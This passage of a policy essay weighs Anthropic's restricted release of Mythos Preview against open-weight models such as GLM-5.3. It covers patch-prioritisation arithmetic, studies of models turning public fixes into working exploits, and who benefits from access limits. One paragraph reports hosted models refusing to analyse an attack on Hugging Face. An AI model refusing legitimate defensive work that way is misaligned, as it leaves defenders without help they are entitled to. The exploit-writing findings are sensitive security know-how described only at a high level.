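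The largest open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 with its 320 billion parameters, are far too big for an ordinary computer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough for consumer hardware were matching the best performance within a year or less. So organised criminals with money for computing may get a capability months before an impulsive teenager does.

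### What defenders can do with six months

Within two months, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then said that checking the reports, telling the people responsible for the software, and writing and distributing the fixes was slower than finding the flaws.

It is unclear how much Mythos Preview sped up the search for flaws. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) found a large, real jump in its ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. They were less sure about its ability to find flaws, because spending on the search rose at the same time as the number of reported vulnerabilities. Partners given $100 million in credits would probably have found many flaws with an older model.

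By June, according to Anthropic, many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write fixes and to check new software before release. The company was discussing with other organisations how to review and repair many more flaws in open-source software.

An invented example shows why the order of repairs matters. Partners find 1,000 serious flaws at once and can fix 100 a month, and each fix takes another month to reach users. A follower's slightly weaker model will be able to find 600 of the flaws. If the partners repair those 600 first, they can use their lead as follows:

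| Lead | Fixes made per month | Fixes that have reached users | Flaws the follower's model can still find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 6 months | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 3 months | 200 | 400 | 200 |

If the partners instead repaired flaws in random order, a six-month lead at 100 fixes a month would leave 300 flaws that the follower's model could find. They could make a better priority list by first running an older or weaker model on the same software, because attackers will probably soon be able to find any flaw that it finds. The third row shows that hiring more people to write fixes can make up for some of the missing time.

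Software is more vulnerable than it seems in the month between writing a security fix and delivering it to users. When open-source developers publish a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this with the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. The model wrote working attacks on six recent releases from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A victim who merely opened a web page could lose files, saved passwords and the data that keeps people logged in to websites.

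So a lead helps most with flaws for which defenders write and deliver a fix before a capable open-weight model comes out. After that, every published fix also gives attackers a hint. Software companies can use the lead to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, for instance by releasing the code and the update together, which will also help with flaws that nobody has found yet. Equipment that people rarely update, such as a hospital scanner or the controls of a water plant, gains much less.

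Six months is long enough to warn governments. Anthropic worked with the US government before it expanded Glasswing. In the last full week of June, eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action about AI and cyberattacks. That gave organisations two months to prepare before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A public account of what Mythos Preview could do would have made the warning easier to justify, though nobody has shown that the model prompted it.

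Shared rules take longer to establish. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic. Laws requiring such documents took at least another year. A developer with a six-month lead can therefore hope that one or two willing rivals will adopt similar access rules in that time, but can't expect legislation unless lawmakers had already started on it.

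Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability reports in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The people who respond to attacks were reportedly strained. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now repairing the internet's software. Without the head start they might have had more to repair, but this can't be checked because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

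### Whom the restriction benefits

Some people suspected that Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was hype or marketing. InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion of this question, in which commenters recalled that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors that the model is very good. But later tests support Anthropic's claim about exploits better than they supported OpenAI's claims about GPT-2, so the warning had substance even if it was also good publicity.

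Z.ai's complaint that a few companies control the best defensive tools raises a more serious commercial objection. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, which could repair their products while smaller rivals waited. Anthropic could build relationships with large customers while charging a high price, and it could decide who qualified. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but by June it had invited roughly 200 organisations, at most 0.2 per cent of that total.

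Defenders left out of an access programme may also lack a good substitute, as Hugging Face found in July when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on it. A small security team without access could face the same refusals and have less expertise to work around them.

In Anthropic's defence, it gave up revenue by not selling its best model to everyone. If it mainly wanted to protect its market, it is odd that it gave early access to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own models. It had to choose its first partners somehow, and companies that make software many other products depend on are a sensible choice. Willison, the programmer who wrote about Stable Diffusion's release in 2022, also thought the restriction was necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

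These points justify a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made it impossible to keep such abilities from malicious users. The claim was somewhat early, since GLM-5.3 had not come out, and it overlooks the value of a few months' delay. But once anyone can download a model that writes exploits, keeping an equally capable hosted model from small defenders does little for safety and still benefits the companies that have access.

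In October the newest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Restricting access to the abilities that GLM-5.3 lacks may still give defenders an advantage. A developer could vet users only for abilities that no open-weight model has yet matched, and announce in advance which test results would end the restriction. Smaller defenders would then know what has to happen before they get access, and outsiders could tell if the company kept the restriction longer than its stated reasons justified.
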